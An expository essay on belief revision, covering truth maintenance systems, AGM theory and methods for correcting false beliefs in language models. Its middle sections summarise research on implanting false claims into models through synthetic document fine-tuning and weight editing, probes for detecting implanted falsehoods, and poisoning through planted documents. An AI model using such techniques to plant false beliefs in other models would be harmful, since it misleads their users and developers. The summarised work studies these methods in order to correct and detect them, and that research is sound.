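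The program can withdraw page A in two ways. To test what would follow without the page, it can consider only environments that leave A out, without changing any labels. To reject the page permanently, it declares {A} a nogood, which produces the last column of the table. Only the claim about Moreau loses all its support. Its empty label means that no consistent set of pages supports the claim, but Moreau may still have designed the bridge.

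To remove the opening date, the program would have to withdraw page A and at least one of pages B and C, leaving no environment in the label. Forbus and de Kleer call this "a very rigid form of rationality", because a program can't drop a belief while it still has a good reason to hold it. For a program that reads the web, this is mostly an advantage. Correcting one page doesn't remove a claim that other pages support, and if the claim is false, the label shows which other pages to check.

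### What the records cost

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, so four pages give 16 and a thousand pages give about 10³⁰¹. De Kleer still considered a thousand assumptions practical, because the system stores only the smallest environments that support each claim, and a small nogood eliminates the huge number of larger environments that contain it. The nogood {A, D} rules out a quarter of all environments, however many other pages there are.

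The labels can still become very long. Suppose that a conclusion depends on ten claims, each supported by two different pages. Any choice of one page per claim is enough to support the conclusion, so its label has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, environments. With five pages per claim, it has almost ten million. The same claim often appears on many web pages, so this problem would probably be common in a system that used pages as its assumptions.

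DeCoste and Collins (1991), in *CATMS*, call this growth label explosion and offer a partial remedy. When a label becomes too long, their system turns the claim into an assumption. In the bridge example, "the bridge opened in 1931" could become assumption P. The label for "Weiss had a bridge open in 1931" would then be {P, D}, however many pages gave the date. To check whether the Weiss claim holds for someone who trusts B, C and D, the system first works out that B and C imply P. This reduces the work of building labels but adds work to answering each question.

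They tested the method with a program that reasons about physical systems. The largest difference was on a problem about a mechanical linkage:

| | Standard ATMS | CATMS |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 24 | 26 |
| Environments considered | 4,270 | 810 |
| Average environments per label | 9.91 | 1.46 |
| Time in seconds | 479.9 | 244.4 |

The standard system considered only a tiny part of the 16.8 million environments that 24 assumptions allow, which supports de Kleer's argument that the worst case is rare. It still took nearly twice as long as CATMS. On a smaller problem, about liquid flowing between two containers, the standard system took 36.4 seconds and CATMS took 33.5. CATMS does not help when a program needs the full labels, as some diagnostic programs do, or when it queries an exponential number of environments.

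A system like Doyle's avoids long labels but has to update its beliefs whenever an assumption changes. Forbus and de Kleer recommend this kind of system when a program rarely switches between sets of assumptions, and the ATMS when it switches often or must find most of the possible solutions.

Supplying the justifications is probably a bigger obstacle to using either system on web text than computing time. In the bridge example, the inference engine has to identify that two differently worded sentences give the same opening date, so that they share a node. It also has to detect that pages A and D disagree, or the contradiction never becomes a nogood. Semnani and colleagues' agent was far from perfect at detecting such conflicts even within Wikipedia.

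The inference engine also needs information about which pages are independent. If page C copied its date from page A, the label {A}, {B, C} makes the opening date look better supported than it is. If the program withdrew page A, it would still keep the date, even though the remaining support also came from page A. To avoid this, the engine would have to record that page C's date depends on page A, but copied pages rarely come with that information.

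A mistake can also be in the reasoning rather than in a page. The town might have two railway stations, so that pages B and C are both correct but describe different ones. The program should withdraw the step that combined them. De Kleer's system can do this with little computation only if that step has its own assumption, say S, which changes the label from {B, C} to {B, C, S}. Without S, the system has to delete the justification directly, which may mean restoring old nogoods and recomputing many labels. De Kleer calls this "a bad idea". So the designer has to decide in advance which steps might turn out to be wrong, and every extra assumption doubles the number of possible environments.

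### Choosing between page A and page D

A truth maintenance system can trace the conflict to pages A and D, but can't determine which one is right. Shapiro notes that such systems are good at finding the beliefs that might be at fault, but that how to choose among them is "much less clear". SNeBR shows those beliefs to the user, who makes the choice. SNePSwD uses an order of importance that the user has supplied. Both methods need someone who already knows something about the sources.

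A program could also choose for itself by giving up as little as possible, a principle that Shapiro takes from AGM theory. Withdrawing page A would remove one conclusion, that Moreau designed the bridge. Withdrawing page D would remove two, that Weiss designed it and that Weiss had a bridge open in 1931. The program would therefore keep page D, but only because the inference engine happened to draw an extra conclusion from it, which has no bearing on who designed the bridge. Somebody planting a false page could exploit the rule by including details that support many other conclusions. Shapiro knew of no working system that used this rule.

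An ATMS can report all the largest consistent views instead of choosing one, but some of them may be absurd. Forbus and de Kleer give the example of a rumor that a person named Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so the program can't assume that Nixon exists and is typical of both groups. It finds three ways to restore consistency: Nixon is an unusual Quaker, Nixon is an unusual Republican, or there is no such person. A reader who knows some American history will reject the third, but the justifications give the program no reason to prefer the other two.

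In de Kleer's circuits, the program could resolve this by taking another measurement of the circuit. A program that has only web pages can look for more pages, but each one adds another assumption that may be false. The existing pages can also agree on something false. The 1931 opening date appears in both of the largest consistent views, but it could still be wrong if pages A and C made the same mistake, and the system would find no contradiction to repair.

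In Krestnikov's experiments, a coherent false rule misled the models more than random errors did, but such a rule could be easier for a TMS to remove. If the inference engine had recorded a(b + c) = ab + c as the reason for a set of wrong answers, withdrawing that one assumption would remove every answer that depended only on it. Random errors have no assumption in common, so somebody would have to find and withdraw them one at a time. But the TMS couldn't identify the false rule by itself. The label for the wrong answer, 2x + 5, would contain the false rule, and the label for the right answer, 2x + 15, would contain the true one. The system would record only that the two rules conflict.

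## Correcting a false belief after training

If an inference engine has recorded the reasons for its conclusions, a truth maintenance system can withdraw a false rule and every conclusion that depended only on it. A trained network has no such record, so nobody can withdraw one of its beliefs this way. Developers can only change the model until it stops treating a false claim as true, then test whether its answers about the claim's consequences have also changed.

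Developers can try to correct a false belief in a trained model in four ways. They can alter a small set of weights directly, which researchers call model editing. They can train the model on new documents that assume the correct claim. If they can find the documents from which the model learned the false claim, they can retrain it without them, or try to approximate the result. They can also leave the weights alone and supply the correction with each question.

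### What should follow from a correction

Model editors usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Beyoncé", "latest album" and "Cowboy Carter", and then change the weights so that the model gives a different object. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that editing has the same goal as belief revision and therefore inherits problems that philosophers haven't solved. The paper lists twelve open problems, some inherited and some specific to language models.

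Suppose an editor changes a model so that it believes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. The edit doesn't determine which, so it is unclear what probability the model should now assign to "Obama is American", and nobody can write an answer key to test it. Ordinary corrections can have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there is little reason to prefer any one of the many other possible homes.

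Which other beliefs should change after a correction also depends on what else the model believes. Abe and Bob agreed about the Liberal Party and Ms. Smith, but only Bob had a reason to change his mind about her vote when the party changed its position. A model with Abe's beliefs would be right to keep its belief about her vote, and a test that marked this as a failure would be unfair. Hase and colleagues point out that tests of editing had ignored such background beliefs.

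To get around these problems, they built a small artificial world where the right answers can be computed. They generated noisy sentences from a database of facts, trained a transformer on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gave the exact probability each related claim should have after an edit. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently diverged from these, so edits failed to spread properly even where the correct probabilities were known.

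Slocum and colleagues later found a practical way around the unclear consequences. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the writer can specify whether the Earth's year has a different length or something keeps it the same. The writer simply chooses the consequences, so the philosophical problem remains unsolved. This may often be enough for correcting a real error, because the missing details can be taken from the real world.

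### Editing a few weights

AlphaEdit, a leading editing method, makes a change such as "the best temperature for baking a cake is 350 °F → 450 °F" in three steps:

1. It searches for a layer of the network that holds the existing fact.
2. It records the network's internal activity for the subject, the old answer and the new answer.
3. It computes a change to that layer's weights that links the subject to the new answer, while restricting the change so that it disturbs other knowledge as little as possible. A sample of 20,000 Wikipedia texts represents the other knowledge.

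Getting a model to give the new answer to a direct question is easier than getting its related answers right. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the example of an edit that changes the identity of the musician Prince's sibling. The edited model should give the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. It should also name the new sibling when asked who the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is, since Prince founded the label. But it should still name the same person as Prince's mother.

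The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether editing a fact also changes its consequences and leaves unrelated facts unchanged. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), the editing method AlphaEdit scored 0.168 out of 1 on this benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the older method ROME scored 0.145.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such low scores. The paper studies edits made with ROME and a related method, MEMIT, such as changing Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton. In the paper's account, the edited layer sends an unusually strong signal for "krypton", and later layers attend to it so heavily that it suppresses "radium". The network still contains the old fact, and anything it derives from that fact by another route stays the same.

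To test this, they looked for a small set of weights in the edited layer that they could switch off to undo an edit. They identified the set using one group of edits, then tried it on edits of other facts. Switching off between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again in 68 to 82 percent of the new cases, depending on the model and method. This is strong evidence that the original facts were still in the model. They didn't test AlphaEdit, but it builds on MEMIT and may well work similarly.

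Edits can also damage a model beyond the fact being changed. In the smallest of the three models, a single ROME edit raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average. MEMIT had almost no such effect on that model.

### Training on documents that assume the claim

Slocum and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with two other methods on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. They implanted false claims in place of true ones, which is the reverse of a correction, but a developer could use the same methods to replace an error with the truth. The 24 claims came in four grades of plausibility:

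| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees defending their colony can fly at over 80 mph |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

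For the prompting method, another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to put at the start of each conversation with Llama, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence facts and edited those into Llama. For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the claim were true, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim.

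**Generality.** Both prompting and document fine-tuning led the model to use the claims in related tasks, though less reliably for egregious claims in practical work such as coding. One model had been fine-tuned to believe that traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, it built this false theory into the code. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest, and making more edits per claim didn't reliably help. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, whose designers intended it for short facts rather than stories with several parts, but the RippleEdits scores suggest that it has trouble with the consequences of short facts too.

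Fine-tuning worked largely because the documents were varied. When the researchers trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead, the model did about as well on direct questions but used the claim much less in related tasks. A truth maintenance system can update every recorded consequence after a single change, whereas fine-tuning here required thousands of generated examples of the claim being applied, many of which probably spelled out the consequences.

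To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to criticise text containing the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim. Beliefs from document fine-tuning mostly survived, while beliefs from prompting often collapsed.

In the Kansas example, 59 percent of voters rejected the amendment, but the fine-tuned model maintained that it had passed by 52 to 48 and attributed the result to high turnout in conservative rural counties. The prompted model also gave the false result at first, but when the researchers asked what was wrong with that answer, it correctly replied that voters had defeated the amendment. The prompt had changed the model's initial answer without displacing what it had learned earlier.

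Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, produce up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. They suggest that current reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning their own firmly held beliefs.

Egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, were the main exception, and they needed more documents. Models came to believe plausible claims after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For one egregious claim, the rate of belief was 80 percent after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50 percent after training repeatedly on 2,000. The probability the original model gave the false answer accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation in success on most measures. Hase and colleagues describe a similar idea from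 the philosophers Quine and Ullian, who pictured beliefs as a web whose core is harder to overturn than its edges.

This is fairly encouraging for anyone correcting a real mistake, since a true claim will usually fit with the rest of what a model has learned. Myths that much of the training text supports would be harder to correct. But the results also mean that a model that has learned a plausible falsehood from enough documents can keep believing it despite a user's best arguments.

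**Internal representation.** The third test used probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. A standard probe, trained on 200 statements about other subjects, mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for claims introduced by prompting, even though the model gave up those beliefs when questioned, so this result alone is weak evidence of belief.

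In a stricter version, the researchers trained probes specifically to catch implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and tested the probes on subjects left out of the probes' training. The probes caught most of the false claims that the model had learned from documents, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before then. Even when a probe succeeds, it doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim, because the probe may have picked up a quirk of the generated documents, such as their frequent use of words expressing surprise.

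#### Warnings and side effects

Adding a warning to a false document may do very little to correct it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every generated document saying that it was meant to make language models believe something false. The models still learned the plausible claims almost as well as before, but learned the egregious ones noticeably worse. When asked, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy. A person who hears that a book about Cleopatra is a novel can stop believing what it says about her children, but these models did not apply the warning while learning.

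Document fine-tuning also has side effects. Models tended to bring up the implanted subject where it didn't belong, although mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the generated documents with a special prefix reduced this. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented substance called orrenite. Models that had each learned one false claim from documents lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, while their scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed. It would be useful to test whether training on a true correction does the same harm, since the cause could be either the falsehood or the narrow range of generated text.

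### Withdrawing evidence during a conversation

A user can also correct a model in conversation, which leaves its weights unchanged. Park, Lim and Choi studied this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), using ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In their simplest task, candidates A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The model must choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority, so it chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again.

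B is still the right choice, because B has the highest score. Doyle's system would keep the conclusion here, because it still has support. The models changed their answer more often than not:

| Task | Before withdrawal | After, when the answer should stay | After, when it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 |
| Following events in a story | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 |
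| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 |

*Percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten models answering without written reasoning.*

The models often seem to treat the withdrawal of a reason as a sign that the conclusion was wrong. This is clearest in the candidate task. On the logic problems, the models often got the first answer wrong too, so some of the later mistakes may just be due to weak logic.

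Having the models write out brief reasoning raised the 46.7 percent to 74.5 percent. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding an average of 3.2 points across the four tasks in cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning on a task added 32 to 53 points on that task, but fine-tuning on the candidate task added only 2 to 6 points on the others. The models may therefore have learned the pattern of each task more than a general habit of checking what support remains. The strongest current models are much more capable than these ten and might do better.

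In this experiment, all the evidence is in the model's context, and the user states exactly which part to ignore. Neither is true for a belief stored in the weights, so the results don't show how a correction would affect one.

### Tracing a belief to its documents

A justification tells a truth maintenance system which beliefs to reconsider. The nearest equivalent for a trained network is data attribution, which estimates how much each training document contributed to an answer. Many methods use influence functions, which estimate what would happen if developers removed one document and trained the model again:

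influence of document z on answer q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for the document, which describes how changing the parameters would affect the model's prediction of it, and g(q) is the same for the answer. H describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. The score is high when a parameter change that helps the model predict the document would also help it predict the answer. Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, so the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

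In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether the documents with high scores are the ones that state the fact. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names, such as Poland and its capital, Warsaw, that appeared together at least ten times in the text. The model got 20.5 percent of them right, or about 660. They then removed every sentence that mentioned both names from one of those 660 facts, along with sentences that mentioned only one of the names if it was not too common, and trained a second model on the remaining text.

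The second model failed on 261 of those facts but still got about 400 right. Its overall score fell by only 3.2 points because it also got some facts right that the first model had missed. Some of the removed facts may have survived under names that the filter didn't recognise. For others, the model may have guessed a common answer or inferred the answer from related facts. Removing the sentences that state a fact therefore often leaves the model able to produce that fact.

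For each fact that did disappear, the researchers looked at the ten sentences that one of the better influence methods ranked highest. Only 19 percent of these sentences mentioned both names in the fact. Another 66 percent mentioned one, for example Paris without France, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, so the ranking isn't necessarily wrong. But a developer can't rely on the top of the list to find the pages that assert a false claim.

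The models were small, and each training run used a single random seed, but larger models have shown a similar problem. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In that study, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

Repetition makes attribution harder still. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested methods on invented facts, so that only the documents stating them could be sources, and found that redundant documents and distractors lowered performance. The bridge example suggests one reason, since removing any single page leaves the opening date in place. A method that measures the effect of removing one document could give pages A, B and C a score of zero. The label {A}, {B, C} records both sets of pages that support the date, though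 popular claims on the web have far more than two such sets.

Some developers of large models don't try to estimate how removing a document would affect the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the calculation as intractable at its scale and instead retrieves training passages similar in meaning to the output. This may well find pages that state a claim, but the model could have learned it elsewhere.

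These difficulties also apply to unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain documents. The exact method is to retrain the model without them, but this takes far too much compute for routine corrections to a large model. Methods that use less compute adjust the existing weights, and a developer then has to check whether the model has lost the information or only stopped repeating it, as happened with radium and krypton.

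If someone planted the documents to change what the model says (poisoning), even exact retraining works only if the developer finds enough of the copies. Retraining might then work better than it did for Wikipedia facts, because an invented claim should have less support from related text. A planted claim that resembles a common myth would be harder to remove.

### Keeping beliefs outside the weights

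Many of these problems would be easier to solve if developers kept the beliefs most likely to change in an explicit store, separate from the network. A search program can find the entries relevant to each question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. To retract a belief, the developer deletes its entry. If the store also holds justifications, a truth maintenance system can find the entries that depended on the deleted one. Park and colleagues suggest this kind of external memory as one way to make facts and their dependencies explicit.

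There is some evidence that retrieval handles the consequences of a correction better than editing weights does. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, retrieval scored 0.438 on RippleEdits with the 7-billion-parameter model, more than twice the score of AlphaEdit or any other weight editor in the comparison. It also came first with a second model, at 0.396. On both models, retrieval scored higher than INLAY, the new method being tested in the paper, so this at least wasn't the result INLAY's developers would have hoped for.

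Deleting an entry from an external store also lets a program start again with a prompt that contains neither the withdrawn statement nor the model's earlier answer. A correction made in conversation leaves both in the context, as it did for the ten models in Park and colleagues' experiment.

But a score of 0.438 still leaves most of the benchmark unsolved, and with a store, every question requires a search and a longer prompt. The search can also miss an entry whose relevance isn't obvious. For example, a question about a bakery's maintenance budget may not mention oven temperatures, but a model that has learned the temperature through training can use it without a search. The old belief also remains in the weights and can resurface under pressure, as it did when the prompted model corrected itself about Kansas.

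The method in Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment might reduce that last problem. They fine-tuned one model on documents about thousands of different false claims, putting each document's claim in a special tag in the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat whatever was in the tag as its own knowledge. They tested it on claims it had never seen in training. On simple questions, the original model acted on the claim without attributing it to the prompt only 9 percent of the time. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000. The model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

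These beliefs were still easier to argue away than those from fine-tuning on a single claim. Sutradhar and Roger designed the method for testing models' behaviour, but a developer could use it with a store of corrections. Removing a claim from the tag should then remove the belief. The same training would make the model more likely to accept a false entry, so the developer would need a way to keep them out of the store.

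## AGM theory and the right to refuse new information

A store of corrections is useful only if false entries stay out of it, so a program needs a rule for rejecting claims. AGM theory, the best-known theory of rational belief change, has no such rule. It is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes. Letting the newest rule override older ones makes sense in law, but giving the newest claim the same priority makes much less sense for a program that reads the web.

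### Three operations and six postulates

AGM theory represents what a person or program believes as a belief set, K, which includes everything that follows from its contents. There are three operations on it:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing, even if the result is contradictory.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
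- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Expansion has only one possible result. Contraction and revision usually have several, so AGM theory sets conditions, or postulates, that any rational result should meet. There are six basic postulates for revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result includes everything that follows from it |
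| Success | p ∈ K * p | The program accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The program adds only p and what follows from p and its old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, the program keeps all its old beliefs |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | The program doesn't end up with a contradiction unless p is one |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of p makes no difference |

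*Cn(X) means everything that follows from X, and ¬p means "not p".*

Two supplementary postulates deal with learning "p and q" together. If q is compatible with the result of revising by p, the program should reach the same beliefs whether it revises by "p and q" at once or revises by p and then adds q.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision from the other two operations:

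K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise by p, the program first gives up "not p", then adds p. The order matters for a belief set, which can't recover from a contradiction. A program that uses a belief base can also add p first and remove the contradiction afterwards.

### Three beliefs and three ways to revise them

Suppose that a program believes three sentences about the town with the disputed bridge:

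1. The bridge opened in the same year as the railway station.
2. The railway station opened in the same year as the town hall.
3. The town hall opened in 1931.

It then learns that the bridge opened in 1928. Its old beliefs imply that the bridge opened in 1931, and therefore that it did not open in 1928. Under the Levi identity, the program has to give up that last conclusion first. Deleting only the conclusion would achieve nothing, because the three sentences would imply it again, so at least one of them has to go:

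| Sentence given up | Bridge | Station | Town hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1928 | 1931 | 1931 |
| 2 | 1928 | 1928 | 1931 |
| 3 | 1928 | 1928 | 1928 |

Each of these revisions is consistent, satisfies all six postulates and removes only one of the three sentences. Logic provides no basis for choosing between them, even though they give different dates for the station and the town hall.

The main construction in AGM theory, partial meet contraction, uses a selection function to make this choice. The program lists the largest sets of old beliefs that don't imply the unwanted sentence. The function selects the best of those sets, and the program keeps only the beliefs that all the selected sets share. If the function rates the first two rows as equally good and the third as worse, the program keeps only sentence 3. It still believes that the town hall opened in 1931, but it no longer holds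 any belief about the station.

The postulates rule out little. The Stanford entry points out that a program can satisfy them by throwing away every old belief whenever new information contradicts any of them. It could also forget that Paris is the capital of France when it learns the bridge's date. Logicians have since proposed extra conditions to protect unrelated beliefs.

### Ranking beliefs by entrenchment

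Gärdenfors proposed that a program should rank its beliefs by how useful they are for inquiry and deliberation, a ranking he called epistemic entrenchment. When the program has to give up beliefs, it gives up the least entrenched first. A law of nature would usually rank above a single observed fact, because it explains more.

The ranking has to respect logic. "The bridge opened in 1931" can't be more entrenched than "the bridge opened before 1950", because giving up the second means giving up the first. To give up "p and q", the program drops whichever of the two is less entrenched, or both if they are tied. In the example, the program might have taken the town hall's date from a tourist leaflet and the other two sentences from council records. If it ranked the leaflet's date lowest, it would give up sentence 3 and date all three buildings to 1928.

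AGM theory doesn't explain where the ranking of beliefs should come from. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, lists several properties that could make a belief more entrenched: being more specific, more recent, older, more probable, or from a source with more authority. Two of these criteria are opposites, and the others can easily conflict. Doyle and Michael Wellman showed that combining such criteria is equivalent to combining voters' preferences, so Arrow's theorem suggests that no method can always combine them rationally. Almeida and Casals also find that AGM theory offers little guidance on how to obtain a ranking from users, data or experts.

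### Why the newest claim should not always win

The success postulate puts a new claim above all of a program's old beliefs, however the program ranks them. This is reasonable if the source is reliable. Garapa (2022) gives the examples of a change in the law and a new observation that contradicts a scientific theory. *Who's the Expert?* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) describes a case in which a reliable blood test shows that one patient has a condition, but two doctors then disagree about whether a second patient has it. Under the success postulate, a program would believe whichever doctor spoke last.

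The same thing would happen with web pages. If a program revised its beliefs after each of the 100 documents about the French duchy, and the last one gave 1492, it would end up believing 1492 even though 70 documents gave 1515. Almeida and Casals note that in AGM theory, new information overrides even entrenched beliefs but loses its special status as soon as the program has accepted it. A language model does better because each document shifts its probabilities only slightly, but the training procedure can't refuse a document either.

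Whether the success postulate does harm also depends on how a program words its input. Garapa discusses a child who reports that a dinosaur broke her grandmother's vase. The child's parent shouldn't believe that a dinosaur did it, but should fully accept that the child said so. Similarly, a program could record "this page dates the bridge to 1928" instead of the date itself. The success postulate would then do no harm, but the program would still have to decide whether to believe the page. In *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, Camargo (2026) notes that AGM theory leaves this kind of information out. The revised belief set includes p, but not the fact that somebody told the program p.

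### Three ways to refuse a claim

Logicians have developed several kinds of revision without the success postulate. Three of the main ones are:

- Credibility-limited revision. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, use a set C of credible sentences. If p is in C, the program revises by p as usual. If not, it changes nothing.
- Selective revision. Fermé and Hansson (1999), in *Selective revision*, use a function f that trims the claim to an acceptable part, and the program revises by that part: K ∘ p = K * f(p). In the vase example, f would keep "the vase is broken" and drop the dinosaur.
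- Screened revision. Makinson proposed in 1997 that a program should protect a core of beliefs. It revises by p only if p is consistent with the core, and it never gives up a core belief in the process.

*Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2020) adds a middle level of credibility. If a claim is at this level, the program gives up its belief that the claim is false but doesn't accept the claim. This would suit a web page that is reliable enough to raise doubt but not to settle the question.

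Suppose a program stores the belief that a bridge opened in 1931. It then reads that the Romans built the bridge and that it is 90 metres long. The length is correct, but the Romans did not build the bridge.

| Method | Does it believe the Romans built the bridge? | Does it still believe the 1931 date? | Does it learn the length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGM revision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Credibility-limited, claim not in C | No | Yes | No |
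| Two-level, claim at the middle level | No | No | No |
| Selective, f keeps only the length | No | Yes | Yes |
| Screened, 1931 date in the core | No | Yes | No |
| Screened, core has nothing against the claim | Yes | No | Yes |

Selective revision gives the best result here, but only because f already separates the true part from the false part. Screened revision works only as well as its core was chosen. Each method relies on someone to make the difficult judgement beforehand and supply it to the program.

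Hansson and colleagues proved that credible sets and protected cores are closely related. They considered credible sets that meet these conditions:

1. No sentence in the set contradicts itself.
2. If a sentence is credible, so is everything that follows from it.
3. If "p or q" is credible, then at least one of p and q is credible.

For any such set, there is a core of beliefs for which the program refuses exactly the claims that contradict the core. (The credible set as a whole can still be inconsistent, since both "Moreau designed the bridge" and "Moreau did not design the bridge" may be credible.)

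This result means that a program of this kind can refuse a claim from the web only if the claim contradicts something in its core, so it would accept an invented story about a person it has no beliefs about. Selective revision often has the same weakness. Under weak maximality, one of the conditions that Fermé and Hansson consider for f, the program must accept the whole of any claim that doesn't contradict its existing beliefs.

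Hansson and colleagues take the credible set as given and don't explain how to choose it. Singleton and Booth point out that such methods assume the reliability of sources is already known. In their hospital example, one doctor had earlier contradicted the blood test, which is a reason to trust the other doctor about the second patient. A program could estimate the reliability of sources from records like this, but it would need something trustworthy, such as the blood test, to check the sources against. Taking the core from the first web pages it processes wouldn't work, because some of those pages will be wrong too.

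In language model training, the nearest thing to a credible set is a data filter that removes documents before training begins. A trained model also has something like entrenchment. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models resisted egregious false claims more than plausible ones, but training on enough documents could still overcome much of that resistance. In credibility-limited revision, by contrast, repeating an incredible claim has no effect.

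All these methods also assume that the old and new information describe the same state of the world. If a town's population has grown since 2010, the program should replace the 2010 figure without concluding that it was wrong at the time. Logicians call this updating. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends partial acceptance and credibility limits to updating.

### Reasons or coherence

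Protecting a core of beliefs only makes sense if those beliefs deserve protection. Doyle compares two views about what justifies keeping a belief. On the foundations view, which truth maintenance systems follow, a program should hold a belief only while the belief has well-founded support. On the coherence view, the program should keep a belief, regardless of its origin, as long as it fits with the program's other beliefs, and should change as little as possible when it learns something new. Doyle's main example of the coherence view is AGM theory.

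The strongest practical argument for coherence is probably that keeping track of the sources of beliefs is, in a phrase Doyle quotes from Gärdenfors, "intellectually extremely costly". Gärdenfors adds that people seldom withdraw a justification, so most beliefs would remain justified even without records. The philosopher Gilbert Harman makes a related argument from psychology, citing experiments which show that people rarely remember why they believe something and often keep believing it after the original evidence has been discredited. Harman considers it rational to keep a belief until there is a special reason to stop.

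Gärdenfors also argued that an entrenchment ranking can do much of the work of recorded reasons. Suppose a program believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. It then gives up the belief that it is raining. Whether it should still believe that Oscar is wearing his hat depends on which of these is more entrenched:

- "If Oscar is wearing his hat, it is raining."
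- "If it is not raining, Oscar is wearing his hat."

If the first is more entrenched, rain was the only reason for the hat, and the program gives up both beliefs. If the second is more entrenched, Oscar wears his hat in any weather, and the program keeps the belief about the hat. The program never recorded a reason, but the ranking contains the same information.

Doyle replies that this doesn't work well when a belief has several independent reasons. Gärdenfors discusses a definition under which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the second. In the original bridge example, withdrawing any one page leaves the 1931 date in place, so by this definition none of the pages is a reason for it.

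Doyle also disputes the argument about computing time. When justifications have no outlists, the time needed to update beliefs grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Revision with a fixed entrenchment ranking can take exponential time, and a ranking that captured all the reasons would need updating about as often as the reasons themselves. A truth maintenance system can also implement Harman's principle by giving every belief a default justification that holds until somebody challenges it.

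Recorded reasons are most useful when a source turns out to be unreliable. AGM theory's recovery postulate requires that if a program gives up a belief and later accepts it again, the program also regains every other belief it lost in giving that one up. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later reports that she had a child, the postulate requires the reader to believe in both the son and the daughter again, although the only evidence for either is still the novel.

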